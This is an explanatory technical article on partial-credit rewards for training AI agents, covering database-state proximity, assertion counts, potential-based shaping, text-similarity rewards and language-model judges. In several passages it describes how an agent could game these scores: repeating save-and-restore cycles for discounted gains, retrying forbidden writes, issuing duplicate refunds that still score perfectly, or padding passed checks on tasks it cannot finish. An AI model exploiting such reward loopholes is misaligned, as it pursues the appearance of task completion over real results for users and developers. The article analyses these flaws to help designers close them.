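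| State | Plain count of three subgoals | Count from the bottom | Fewest moves left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue on red, green on the table | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All three blocks on the table | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Green on blue, blue on red | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Red on green, blue on the table | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Green on blue, red on the table | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red on green, green on blue | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Among these six states, one with a higher count from the bottom never needs more moves than one with a lower count. But the count doesn't measure the remaining work exactly. With blue at the bottom, red in the middle and green on top, the count is 1, but the agent needs four moves, one more than from the start.

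Some problems are hard to repair this way. Korf tested whether the number of correct pieces on a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube is related to the distance to the goal. The puzzle has only 3,674,160 states, so a program could compute the fewest moves from each one to the solution. The average was 8.76 moves and the maximum was 11. Korf tried four natural scores, including the number of pieces in the correct position and orientation, and the number of neighbouring pairs placed correctly relative to each other.

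None of the four scores correlated positively with closeness to the goal. For almost every value of each score, the states with that value averaged within 10% of 8.76 moves from the solution. The exceptions were the states that looked most nearly solved, which were further away than average. An agent rewarded for correct pieces would learn to produce cubes that look nearly solved but are no easier to solve.

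Serializable subgoals don't necessarily take equal amounts of work either. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* shows that a problem with n serializable subgoals can require a solution whose length grows exponentially with n. An agent with half the fields right may therefore have done much less than half the work, even if none of that work has to be undone.

### Scoring that takes dependencies into account

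Most fields in a customer record are easier to get right than a Rubik's Cube, because an agent can usually correct one field, such as an address, without disturbing another, such as a refund. The number of correct fields is then a fair estimate of progress. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner (2012) found that single goals are usually easy to reach, even in domains designed to test planners. They split standard planning problems into 37,921 problems with one goal each. A simple search that used the goal only to check whether it had been reached solved 34,627 of them, or 91%. They conclude that the difficulty of such benchmarks comes mainly from combining goals.

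Their planner for combined goals counts a subgoal as achieved only if a test indicates that the planner won't have to undo it later. The test is approximate, and the planner can still end up in a state from which the goal is unreachable. A developer can apply the same idea to the shop's reward. After a rollout, a program can restore the final state, run the missing calls and check whether they produce the target state. In the shop that locks modified orders, B would fail this test, and the developer could withhold credit for its two correct fields. The check takes extra computing time, and it can reject a state from which some other sequence of calls would have reached the target.

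Developers can also build the order of the work into the score. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026), a language model writes programs that estimate the number of actions remaining. Its first program for the blocks problem counted two actions for each misplaced block, with small corrections, and gave poor estimates for states in which blocks got in each other's way. The final version tracks which misplaced blocks depend on which others. In a task where satellites take pictures, the first program estimated each missing picture separately, although turning to one target can move the satellite away from another and switching instruments can require a new calibration. The final version treats each satellite's remaining work as a sequence, so every move that lowers the estimate removes a real step.

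Fixing the order of subgoals doesn't always help a planner achieve them. *Engineering a Conformant Probabilistic Planner* (2011) reports that building a tower from the top down almost always forces a planner to undo its first subgoals. On a problem with eight blocks, ordering the subgoals from the bottom up made one search strategy usable and another unusable.

For the lamp order, a developer can treat the address and the status as one item if a single call sets both, and give credit for the refund amount only if the new lamp is right, since the amount depends on its price. This requires knowing how the shop's software links the fields. A gate should cover only records that no correct solution has to change. If it fired whenever the agent temporarily set a required field to a wrong value, it would penalize the kind of detour that is unavoidable in the blocks problem once a tower has been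 started in the wrong order.

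## Weighted and normalized state differences

Counting correct fields among the required changes leaves out anything the agent did elsewhere in the database. A state difference covers the whole database, but most tasks touch only a tiny part of it. If the score is the share of the shop's 1,000 fields that match the target, rollout A gets 0.995 for doing nothing. An agent that always stops after two changes could average 0.997, which sounds excellent. To get a useful scale, the developer has to choose what to divide the difference by and how much each error counts.

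### Dividing by the initial distance

In LOGIGEN, Zeng and colleagues divide by the distance the agent had to cover. They first count the rows that differ between two states s and s′:

DIFF(s, s′) = Σ |rows(T, s) △ rows(T, s′)|

The sum runs over all tables T, rows(T, s) is the set of rows in table T after canonicalization, and △ is the symmetric difference, in which a wrong row usually counts twice. For the lamp order, the initial distance Δ₀ between the initial state and the target is therefore 6. The proximity after turn t is

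P_t = 1 − min(DIFF(s_t, s_target), Δ₀) / (Δ₀ + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

| Rollout | Share of matching fields | DIFF | Proximity P |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.995 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 0.997 | 4 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.999 | 2 | 0.67 |
| D | 0.999 | 2 | 0.67 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Doing nothing now scores about 0, however large the database is. C and D still tie, because each leaves one row wrong.

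The formula can miss a repeated action. Suppose the shop stores each refund as a new row and the agent issues the $15 refund twice. The two rows differ only in their IDs and timestamps, so they become identical after canonicalization, and the set keeps only one of them. The agent scores 1 even though the customer receives $30. Comparing how many times each row occurs avoids this error.

Proximity also misses errors when the agent should refuse a request. In that case the target is the initial state, so Δ₀ is 0 and the formula caps every difference at 0. An agent that cancels a non-refundable ticket therefore gets a proximity of 1, the same as one that refuses. Zeng and colleagues define success separately as DIFF = 0, so the cancellation still counts as a failure. A developer who trains on proximity needs exact match for these tasks.

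### What the cap hides

The cap at Δ₀ keeps every score between 0 and 1, so one very bad rollout can't make the differences among the others in its GRPO group negligible. But once the final state is as far from the target as the initial state was, more damage does not lower the score further.

Suppose the agent completes the lamp order and alters three other customers' records. DIFF is 6, so it scores 0, as if it had done nothing. If it alters 300 records, it also scores 0. A developer can preserve the difference with a score that flattens out gradually, such as

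Δ₀ / (Δ₀ + DIFF).

This gives 1 at the target, 0.5 for doing nothing or damaging three records, and 0.01 for damaging 300. Doing nothing no longer scores 0, but that doesn't matter in training because the baseline removes any constant offset.

### How the denominator ranks tasks

GRPO cancels the denominator when it divides by the standard deviation. If training uses a critic, or a baseline without that division, the denominator determines how much one task counts relative to another.

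The agent gets four of five changes right in the lamp order and 10 of 20 right in a bulk order in the same database. The last row of the table assumes that the developer sorts tasks into types and uses 5 for small order changes and 25 for bulk orders.

| Divide by | Credit for the lamp order | Credit for the bulk order |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 fields | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| The task's required changes | 0.80 | 0.50 |
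| A fixed scale of 20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| A scale for each type of task | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Dividing by the task's required changes measures how much of the task the agent finished, while a fixed scale measures how much work it did. Neither is right in general. On the fixed scale, a half-finished bulk order scores higher than a completed lamp order, which would score 0.25.

Many tasks come with a list of checks instead of a complete target state, and the obvious way to normalize the score is to divide by the number of checks. But if five checks cover required changes and five cover records that must stay the same, an agent that does nothing scores 50%. Developers can avoid this by running the checks on the initial state and giving credit only for those that fail there.

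### One scale for all tasks

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, use a fixed scale. They trained a model with 122 billion parameters to work in a Linux shell, sometimes for more than 300 tool calls per task. After each rollout, a program runs the task's assertions, which are small tests of the resulting system, and the agent's reward is

r = n / 20,

where n is the number of assertions that pass. The team chose 20 because about 90% of the 15,000 training tasks have no more assertions than that. The median is 4 and the maximum about 35.

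The team counts passed assertions instead of dividing by each task's total because the tasks differ in difficulty. Passing 10 of 20 assertions on a hard task can take far more work than passing 2 of 4 on an easy one, yet both give a ratio of 0.5. The team designed harder tasks to have more assertions, each meant to represent a similar amount of work, though they call this principle approximate. They also keep the reward scale fixed, because dividing by the highest count in each batch would keep changing the values the critic has to learn to predict.

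The choice matters because the team runs each task only once per training step, so there is no group to normalize within. They also tried GRPO with the same tasks and reward. The GRPO version solved 51.7% of the 89 tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark after both 10 and 20 steps, while the version with a critic solved 56.2% after 10. The gap is four tasks, and repeated tests of one checkpoint (a saved version of the model) vary by about three.

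A fixed scale gives little weight to finishing small tasks. An agent earns 0.2 for completing a task with four assertions, but 0.25 for passing five of 20 assertions and giving up. The average reward levelled off at about 0.35, or seven assertions. Half the tasks have at most four assertions, so they can add at most 0.1 to this average. If the program could read every report, the other half therefore supplied at least 71% of the reward.

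When a report is missing or unreadable, the program scores a solved task 1 and any other task 0, so that a solved task never scores zero. But the same four-assertion task then scores 1 instead of 0.2. The fallback should use the same scale as the normal score, for example by giving a solved task credit for all its assertions.

The team ran three main training campaigns. The scores are the percentages of Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks solved.

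| Reward | Training tasks | Starting model | Score at start | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved or not | 14,601 from a public collection | Untrained for these tasks | 43.8 | 47.2 |
| n / 20 | 37,484 synthetic | After imitation training | 49.4 | 59.9 |
| n / 20 | 15,000 selected synthetic | After imitation training | 49.4 | 64.0 |

Yang and colleagues point out that the campaign with the binary reward never exceeded the supervised baseline of 49.4%. However, it started below that baseline, at 43.8%, and improved by 3.4 percentage points to 47.2%. It also used different tasks and a critic that began without preparation, whose predictions were worse than a constant guess for 30 of the 58 recorded steps. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment changed only the reward. The difference between 47.2% and 64.0% is therefore weak evidence of the effect of partial credit alone.

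The reward was also a poor guide to progress within the best campaign. It rose from 0.25 to about 0.345 in the first 50 steps and then stayed between 0.34 and 0.36, but the benchmark score rose from around 56% to 64% over the next 60 steps. The team thinks the agent was satisfying different assertions rather than more of them. An agent can complete more tasks without passing more assertions if fewer of the assertions it passes belong to tasks it doesn't finish.

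Counting assertions can also encourage an agent to keep working to pass a few more. In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, the number of turns kept growing. The paper lists two failed attempts to reshape the reward but describes how only one of them failed. That attempt added a penalty for length, but rollouts still grew past 50 turns without levelling off. The 122-billion-parameter run used no length penalty, and its average number of turns rose from 10.4 to about 21 before levelling off.

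An earlier version of the reward used a ratio, with T as the number of assertions. It gave 1 for a solved task and 0.4 × n/T otherwise, so incomplete work could never earn more than 0.4. The team kept this version for comparison but doesn't report a matched result. The ratio would have fixed the low reward for finishing small tasks, but it would have given half of an easy task the same reward as half of a hard one.

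### A scale for each type of task

In a later project, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-RSI*, argue that a single scale gives too much weight to types of task that happen to have many checks. They sort terminal tasks into families and divide by a number specific to each:

r = n / D,

where D is the 90th percentile of the number of checks in that family. The divisors range from 1 to 795. A fixed divisor of 20 would have given a family at the top of this range rewards of up to about 40.

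The 90th percentile is less sensitive than the maximum to a single unusually long task, but it lets some rollouts score above 1. The team examined 4,352 rollouts, of which 3,104 had failed, and found that the failed rollouts received 50.09% of all the reward. Of these failures, 158 scored at least 1, and 48 had passed every scenario check that ran but failed the final verification. In the shop, D fails in a similar way.

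For the next phase, the team changed the reward to

r = S + n / (n + D′),

where S is 1 if the task passes the complete verification and 0 otherwise, and D′ is an adjusted divisor. The second term grows with every passed check but never reaches 1. Every failure therefore scores below 1 and every success at least 1. Each further check also adds less than the one before, which reduces the incentive to collect checks in a task the agent can't finish.

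If both divisors are 5 for the lamp order and n counts the required changes that are right, the rewards are:

| Rollout | n | n / 5 | S + n / (n + 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| C | 4 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| E | 5 | 1 | 1.50 |

The old reward gives D and E the same score, while the new one gives E a full point more. The new reward still ranks D slightly above C, because the altered phone number's only effect is to prevent D from earning the point for success.

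The adjusted divisors depend on how agents had performed in each family. The team doubled the divisor for the eight families with at least 20 failures that averaged 0.6 or more, so that failures there earned less. For nine families with long rollouts and low rewards, they cut it to a quarter, so that the agent got more credit for partial progress. The average reward in those nine families rose from 0.23 to 0.32, but the share of reward going to failures was slightly higher than it would have been with the old divisors.

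The new reward cut the failures' share of the reward from 50.09% to 28.72% on the same 4,352 rollouts. The gap between success and failure is more informative for training, because the baseline removes whatever the two have in common. That gap grew from 0.60 to 1.26 on average. This recalculation measures only how the reward is distributed, so it doesn't establish what an agent learns from it.

The training results are harder to interpret. The team alternated between reinforcement learning and imitation, in which the model learns from rewritten versions of its own successful rollouts. The table shows success rates in percent on four terminal benchmarks, averaged over three evaluation runs. The last row is calculated from the changes the paper reports.

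| Stage | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Terminal-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First imitation stage | 70.10 | 6.80 | 6.10 | 54.00 |
| Reinforcement learning with n / D | 77.53 | 14.29 | 16.67 | 69.50 |
| Second imitation stage | 86.52 | 15.00 | 17.46 | 76.00 |
| Reinforcement learning with the new reward, step 18 | 86.52 | 16.95 | 19.84 | 79.00 |
| The same run, step 20 | 86.52 | 14.29 | 17.46 | 76.00 |

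The old reward accompanied large gains even though half of it went to failures. The new one added two to three percentage points on three benchmarks, but two more training steps erased all of these gains. The team chose the step 18 checkpoint after seeing the results, and they say a proper choice requires separate validation tasks. They also trained the second phase with the old reward. The step 18 checkpoint beat that run on three benchmarks and was 0.19 points behind on the fourth, but they say they still lack a matched comparison of the rewards.

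### Weighting the required changes

Denominators set the scale for whole tasks, while weights decide which fields matter within a task. If c_i is 1 when required change i is right and 0 otherwise, the weighted score is

R = Σ w_i c_i / Σ w_i − h,

where w_i is the weight of change i and h is a penalty for side effects.

The most natural way to set weights is by how much harm each error does. The shop might give the address a weight of 3 because a wrong one loses the parcel, the product 2, the refund amount 2, and the refund method 3. If its software sets the order status automatically when the address changes, the status can have a weight of 0. B then scores 0.3 instead of 0.4, and C scores 0.7 instead of 0.8. These weights are judgments, but they are easier to defend than equal weights, which make the score depend on how the database divides information into fields.

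Weighting by difficulty is less straightforward, because GRPO already does some of it. A field that every rollout in a group gets right adds the same amount to every score, so the baseline removes it. If a field has weight w and a share p of the rollouts get it right, its contribution to the scores has a standard deviation of w√(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5w at a success rate of 50% but only 0.14w at 2%. A field the agent almost never gets right therefore has little influence unless the developer gives it more weight. At a 2% success rate, it needs about 3.6 times the weight of a field at 50% to have the same influence.

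Weighting fields by difficulty can backfire if the agent fails because the target is wrong. If no agent could have worked out a recorded value from the request, its success rate will be near zero, and the field would get the largest weight in the task. Developers should check such fields before increasing their weight. Weights that follow the agent's success rate also change during training, which makes scores from different weeks hard to compare and means a critic has to predict scores whose definition keeps changing. Yang and colleagues therefore keep their divisors fixed within each phase of training.

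A field can also be rare across tasks. If only one order in 50 involves a gift card, the agent gets little practice with it. Giving the refund method a higher weight makes it count more relative to other fields in the same order, but GRPO cancels any factor that applies to the whole task. Running gift-card orders more often works with any training method and leaves the scores unchanged.

### Setting the penalty for harm

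Like F1, LOGIGEN's proximity penalizes side effects less on bigger tasks. If an order is otherwise complete, damaging one existing row lowers proximity by 1/3 when three rows had to change, but by only 1/20 when 20 did. Subtracting a separate penalty h avoids this.

How large h must be to give D a negative advantage depends on the other rollouts. With the shop's weights, the five attempts score 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1 − h and 1, so D falls below the group's average only if h is greater than 0.5. Without E in the group, h must exceed 0.67. In a group containing D and several perfect rollouts, any penalty is enough. A small penalty can therefore encourage damage early in training and discourage it later.

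A very large penalty can make doing nothing score better than attempting the task. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 on average for the required changes and damages something in half of its attempts. If each damaging attempt incurs a penalty of h, the agent's average score is 0.5 − 0.5h. When h is greater than 1, that average is below the 0 it would get for doing nothing. A developer who wants a harsh penalty from the start can use tasks that the agent already completes fairly often, or first train it by imitation to leave other records alone.

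The penalty should also increase with the amount of damage, up to a limit. For n damaged records and a maximum penalty H, the formula H × n/(n + 1) gives half the maximum for one record, 90% for nine and 99.9% for 900. Unlike with a gate, an agent that has made one mistake still has a reason not to make another. The developer can also weight the records, giving no weight to a log entry, a small weight to an unnecessary draft and a large weight to a stranger's contact details.

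Some harmful attempts do not change the state. When LOGIGEN's database rejects a write for breaking a business rule, the distance to the target stays the same, so Zeng and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty for each rejected write. Without it, an agent could try forbidden actions without consequence until one worked. The drawback is that the agent is penalized even though it may learn the rule from the error message and then find a permitted alternative. This probably happens often, because the system deliberately creates initial states that are one action away from breaking a rule.

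### What summing rewards loses

When a reward has separate terms for required changes and side effects, the developer must decide whether GRPO should normalize their sum or each term separately. *GDPO* found that normalizing each reward separately worked better in a tool-calling experiment. Normalizing the sum loses information even when all the terms have the same scale.

Suppose each rollout gets 1 point for completing the order and 1 point for leaving other records unchanged, and the agent attempts each of two orders twice. On the first order, one rollout completes it and the other doesn't, but neither changes other records, so their totals are 2 and 1. On the second order, one rollout completes it without changing other records, while the other fails and also changes another record, so their totals are 2 and 0.

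| | Totals | Advantages from the normalized sum | Sum of separately normalized advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 2 and 1 | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 |
| Second order | 2 and 0 | +1 and −1 | +2 and −2 |

Normalizing the sum gives the same update for both orders. Separate normalization preserves the fact that the second failure was worse on both counts.

Normalization also penalizes harm more heavily when it is rare. If one of eight rollouts damages a record, its advantage for the safety term is −2.65, while each of the others gets +0.38. If four of the eight damage a record, each of those four gets only −1. This is useful for serious harm, which should become rare as training proceeds. It is unhelpful if the term measures something trivial, such as an extra log entry, unless the developer reduces the term's weight after normalization.

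### Paying for progress after every turn

A score on the final state can't show which call caused the damage in D. Because a program can compute the proximity after every turn, it can also pay the agent for each change in proximity:

r_t = P_t − P_(t−1).

For the lamp order, these payments are:

| Call | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the new address | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Swap the lamp | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
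| Issue the refund | 0 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Alter another customer's phone number | – | −0.33 | – |
| Total | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

D receives a negative reward at the step where the agent changed the phone number. C receives no reward for its refund because the payment row was wrong before the call and is still wrong afterwards.

The payments add up to the final proximity minus the initial proximity, since every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

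(P₁ − P₀) + (P₂ − P₁) + … + (P_T − P_(T−1)) = P_T − P₀.

An agent that saves the new address, restores the old one and saves the new one again gets +0.33, −0.33 and +0.33, the same total as if it had saved the new address once. If the program rewarded only improvements, the agent would score 0.67 and could keep raising its score by repeating the cycle.

The cancellation is exact only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Many reinforcement learning methods multiply rewards by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, saving and restoring the address gives the agent 0.33 − 0.99 × 0.33, or about 0.003 per cycle. This gain is small, but the agent can repeat the cycle. Using γP_t − P_(t−1) as the reward instead removes the gain.

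LOGIGEN's cap can also shift the penalty for a mistake to a later, correct call. At the start of a task, the proximity is already 0 and can't fall further, so an agent that alters the phone number in its first call gets no penalty at that turn. The next correct call gets no reward, because it only brings the distance back to Δ₀. The final score is the same as D's.

### Proximity and the guarantee of potential-based shaping

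The payment γP_t − P_(t−1) has the form that Ng, Harada and Russell studied in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999). Suppose an agent already receives a reward for the true goal. A developer can assign a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this extra reward never changes which behaviour is best. In a task that ends, the guarantee requires the potential to be 0 after the end. The extra payments then add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state. That amount is the same whatever the agent does.

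Rewarding only changes in proximity doesn't meet these conditions, because there is no separate reward for the true goal and the agent keeps the potential of its final state. The rewards are therefore equivalent to a single reward for final proximity, which can favour different behaviour from a reward for exact match.

Suppose a fault in the shop's software cancels all the changes half the time when an agent asks for a gift-card refund. An agent that requests the gift card reaches the target in half its attempts and ends in the initial state in the other half, for an average proximity of 0.5. An agent that uses the credit card always ends like C, with a proximity of 0.67, but never completes the order. Proximity therefore favours the credit card, even though exact match favours the gift card. The two rewards can conflict like this when completing a task is uncertain, but they would agree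 if the agent could always reach the target.

To restore the guarantee, the developer can pay 1 for exact match at the end and take back the final proximity. Without discounting, C and E then receive:

| Payment | C | E |
|---|---|---|
| Progress during the rollout | +0.67 | +1 |
| Return of the final proximity | −0.67 | −1 |
| Exact match | 0 | +1 |
| Total | 0 | 1 |

Each rollout's total reward is now the same as under exact match. Plain GRPO therefore gains nothing from the intermediate rewards if it adds them up and gives every token the same advantage, because the totals in a group of failed rollouts still have no variance. The intermediate rewards can help only if the training method assigns credit to individual turns, for example with a critic that learns from them which early states are promising.

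This guarantee is not claimed for the other systems. Yang and colleagues say that their success-prioritized reward is not equivalent to maximizing the probability of success and lacks the invariance that potential-based shaping provides. T1 uses neither shaping nor rewards at each turn. The agent receives its whole reward at the last token, and the critic must assign credit to earlier decisions.

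### LOGIGEN's results on τ²-bench

For training, Zeng and colleagues don't simply add up the payments. They compute the usual GRPO advantage A_i for rollout i and then adjust it for each turn t:

A_it = A_i + min(r_t, 0).

A step away from the target or a rejected write lowers that turn's advantage, but progress does not raise it. The stated reason is that a call can bring the agent closer to the target without being the best choice, so rewarding it could reinforce a mediocre route. The rule penalizes a mistake even if the agent later corrects it and completes the task, but it also penalizes necessary detours, such as taking apart a badly started tower in the blocks problem.

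The team trained two sizes of Qwen3 and tested them on τ²-bench. They first trained the models to imitate about 3,000 successful rollouts, then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained the same models by imitation alone on 20,000 rollouts. The scores are average success rates in percent.

| Model | Before training | 3,000 examples | 3,000 examples, then reinforcement learning | 20,000 examples |
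|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 30.8 | 53.5 | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| 32 billion parameters | 40.7 | 62.7 | 79.5 | 77.5 |

The larger model nearly doubled its score, from 40.7% to 79.5%, but more than half of the gain came from the first 3,000 examples. Imitation on the full set did almost as well as reinforcement learning at 32 billion parameters and slightly better at 8 billion. For the smaller model, reinforcement learning scored higher than full imitation in the retail domain (79.5% versus 74.1%) but lower in the airline domain (54.7% versus 61.5%). The reward brought large gains after the first 3,000 examples, but training on more examples also helped.

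None of the experiments isolates the effect of partial credit. The closest one compares the turn-by-turn adjustment with plain GRPO. The adjusted version learned faster and ended with higher scores, clearly for the smaller model but only slightly for the larger one. If A_i comes from exact match, this supports adding penalties for steps backward to a binary reward. If it comes from proximity, both versions already had partial credit. Either way, the adjustment adds no reward for progress, so the comparison doesn't test whether rewarding progress helps.

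## Similarity scores for text, files and screens, including learned ones

Suppose the shop also wants a note on the lamp order that tells the next employee what happened. "Refund approved" and "money sent back" would both be acceptable, but exact match passes only the wording in the target. Documents, code patches and screenshots have the same problem, because each has too many correct versions to list. A similarity score measures how close the agent's version comes to the recorded one. The simplest scores count shared characters, and others use a trained model to compare meaning. Trained models detect more real differences, but they need more computation and their errors are harder to predict.

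### Counting shared characters and words

Python's standard library includes a text comparison called SequenceMatcher. It finds the longest block of characters that two texts share, then repeats the search to the left and right of that block. The score is

2M / T,

where M is the number of matched characters and T is the total number of characters in both texts. Token F1 applies the F1 formula to words instead of database changes and ignores their order. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts shared sequences of words.

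The table compares three notes with the target "refund approved".

| Agent's note | Effect | Character similarity | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund approved | same | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| refund not approved | opposite | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| money sent back | nearly the same | 0.27 | 0 |

Both scores are higher for the note that would mislead the next employee. Character similarity can also rank wrong code above correct code. If the correct line is `if total > 15`, the wrong line `if total < 15` has a character similarity of 0.92, while the equivalent line `if 15 < total` has only 0.62.

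These formulas need no training, but their values have no fixed meaning. A developer can calibrate them by scoring versions known to be right and others known to be wrong, then looking for a threshold that separates the two groups, but no such threshold exists in either example above.

Comparing code structure helps with some rewordings. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) rewards a security fix for resembling a human-written one in wording, syntax, and control and data flow. A patch that doesn't parse gets 0. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) defines one reward that mixes syntactic and structural similarity and another for passing tests. But `total > 15` and `total < 15` differ by only one operator, so a structural score would still rate them as close.

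Developers have fewer alternatives to similarity scores when the output can't be run. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* lists similarity as the usual reward for describing code in words, but execution as the usual reward for translating code between programming languages.

### SWE-RL and its successors

*SWE-RL*, from Meta, uses character similarity to train a model on merged code changes from GitHub. The team filtered its collection to about 11 million changes and selected bug fixes linked to a written issue. The model reads the issue and the complete files, then writes its edits. A program turns the edits into a patch. The reward is −1 if the format is wrong, and otherwise it is the patch's SequenceMatcher score against the merged patch.

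If a fix changes five lines of a 1,000-line file, the untouched file is already almost identical to the target. Comparing patches instead of whole files avoids giving credit for that existing similarity, just as dividing by the required changes does for a database.

The team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO for 1,600 steps, using 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems per step. This made about 819,000 rollouts in total, all scored without running any code. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues, when each model got the right files and made one attempt.

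| Model | Correct format | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Imitation training | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with text similarity | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the gain over the original model probably came from learning the format. The advantage over imitation training, 5.2 percentage points or 26 issues, is more informative. The paper's headline result of 41.0% relied on running code, because the system generated 500 patches per issue and used tests to choose one.

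The team also trained a version with a discrete reward, which gave a correctly formatted patch 1 if it matched the merged one exactly and 0 otherwise. This version learned the format about as well but repaired fewer issues. Its average reward was still about zero at the end of training, because the model almost never reproduced a developer's patch character for character. In most groups, then, the only differences in score would have been between −1 for a bad format and 0 for everything else, so the model could learn the format from them but nothing about the repair.

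This is good evidence that partial credit works better than exact match when exact matches almost never occur, but it doesn't show that text similarity is a good measure of a repair. *SWE-RL* acknowledges that the reward may discourage a model from exploring fixes that work equally well but look different.

*Nemotron-Cascade* later compared this text-similarity reward with one in which a language model judges whether two patches mean the same thing. Models trained with the judged score repaired more code. Setting all scores below 0.5 to zero improved results with text similarity but not with the judged score, probably because unrelated patches still share brackets, keywords and variable names. Differences between low text-similarity scores are therefore mostly accidental, but GRPO still uses them to update the model.

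### Comparing embeddings

An embedding model turns a text or image into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that items with similar content get similar vectors. The usual score is cosine similarity,

(u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u and v are the two vectors, u · v is their dot product, and |u| and |v| are their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and can't fall below −1.

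Embeddings can place "money sent back" close to a target of "refund approved" although the phrases share no words. But they may also place "refund not approved" close to the target, because it is about the same subject. Names, dates and amounts cause a similar problem, since a sentence about a $15 refund is very similar to one about a $50 refund. Developers should therefore calibrate the score on pairs that differ in exactly these details, as well as on unrelated texts, which are easy to tell apart.

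Training can also raise embedding similarity without improving the text. *DP-RFT* (2026) trains models to write synthetic text that resembles a private collection, such as medical abstracts. Its reward combines similarity with a second term meant to prevent this. Without that term, the synthetic texts became more similar to the private collection, but models trained on them performed notably worse.

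*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) found a different failure in translation between Tibetan and Chinese. With embedding similarity as the only reward, the model often mixed the two languages. A mixed sentence can keep the meaning, so the score did little to discourage mixing. Adding a reward for staying in the target language fixed this. In the same test, adding BLEU pulled the model back toward copying the reference wording. However, the paper measured success by semantic similarity, which the model was already trained to increase, so it doesn't establish that readers would prefer the translations.

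### Language models as judges

A language model acting as judge can read the customer's request, the target, the agent's final state and written criteria, then return a verdict or a score. Unlike an embedding, it can account for "not" reversing the meaning of a sentence, and developers can tell it which differences matter. They calibrate the judge by comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same rollouts.

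*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, from PayPal, uses language models for the whole evaluation, including the customer, the tools, the state tracker (which infers the state) and the judge. Each of the 208 scenarios specifies the customer's goal, the initial records, the expected final state and the agent's expected behaviour. After every tool call, the state tracker rereads the full conversation instead of only updating its last estimate, so that an early mistake doesn't carry over. The judge also distinguishes failures caused by the agent from those caused by the simulated customer.

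The paper reports more than 90% agreement between the judges and human experts, but agreement on whether the agent completed the goal was only 82.7%. Agreement was 94.7% on whether the simulated tools had invented facts, and the same for the simulated customer. The three figures average 90.7%, which is probably where "more than 90%" comes from. The paper counts agreement only when two experts and the judge all gave the same label, so some of the disagreement may be between the experts. The sample was small, at 50 conversations.

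In a separate check of 50 intermediate states, the tracker was right 92% of the time. Its errors can spread because the simulated tools read from the inferred state. With a weaker model as the tracker, the share of conversations with invented tool results rose from 1.33% to 3.61%.

The team also replaced the models that run the evaluation. The table shows the percentage of goals each agent completed.

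| Agent | GPT-5 in all roles | GPT-5 simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro in all roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 85.76 | 75.78 | 86.59 |
| Qwen3-30B after imitation training | 77.34 | 71.89 | 79.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.08 | 65.79 | 70.56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.74 | 62.22 | 68.61 |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.64 | 53.75 | 64.59 |

The ranking is the same in every column, but replacing only the judge lowered the scores by 5 to 12 points. Most scores recovered when Gemini also ran the simulation, so it isn't simply a stricter judge. A completion rate from such a system is therefore meaningful only when compared with others from the same set-up, and developers should not change the judge partway through training.

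A judge's reliability also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct rollouts and 5% of incorrect ones. If the agent succeeds half the time, about 5% of the passes are wrong. If it succeeds 2% of the time, about 73% are wrong, because there are many more failures to misjudge. Developers should therefore test a judge on rollouts from the agent they are training, and retest it as the agent changes.

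### Screens that look alike

Screenshots can be compared by their pixels, much as text is compared by character overlap. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions of two images and gives 1 if the images are identical. It can easily miss changes that matter to the task. Ticking a checkbox of 20 by 20 pixels hardly changes the score, because the box covers less than 0.02% of a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, but a harmless notification can change it a lot.

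Some differences between states don't appear on the screen. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an altered configuration file behind an unchanged screenshot. The paper studies whether agents can undo a mistake and return a computer to an earlier state, which requires a way to decide whether two states are equivalent. It treats them as equivalent if the same subsequent actions lead to the same outcome from both.

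To apply it, they keep only successful rollouts whose actions complete the task three times in a row when replayed. They return to a point in the middle of a rollout, make the agent go wrong, and ask it to restore the earlier state. A program then replays the rest of the original actions. The recovery counts as successful if the replay completes the task and the restored screen has an SSIM of at least 0.99 with the original.

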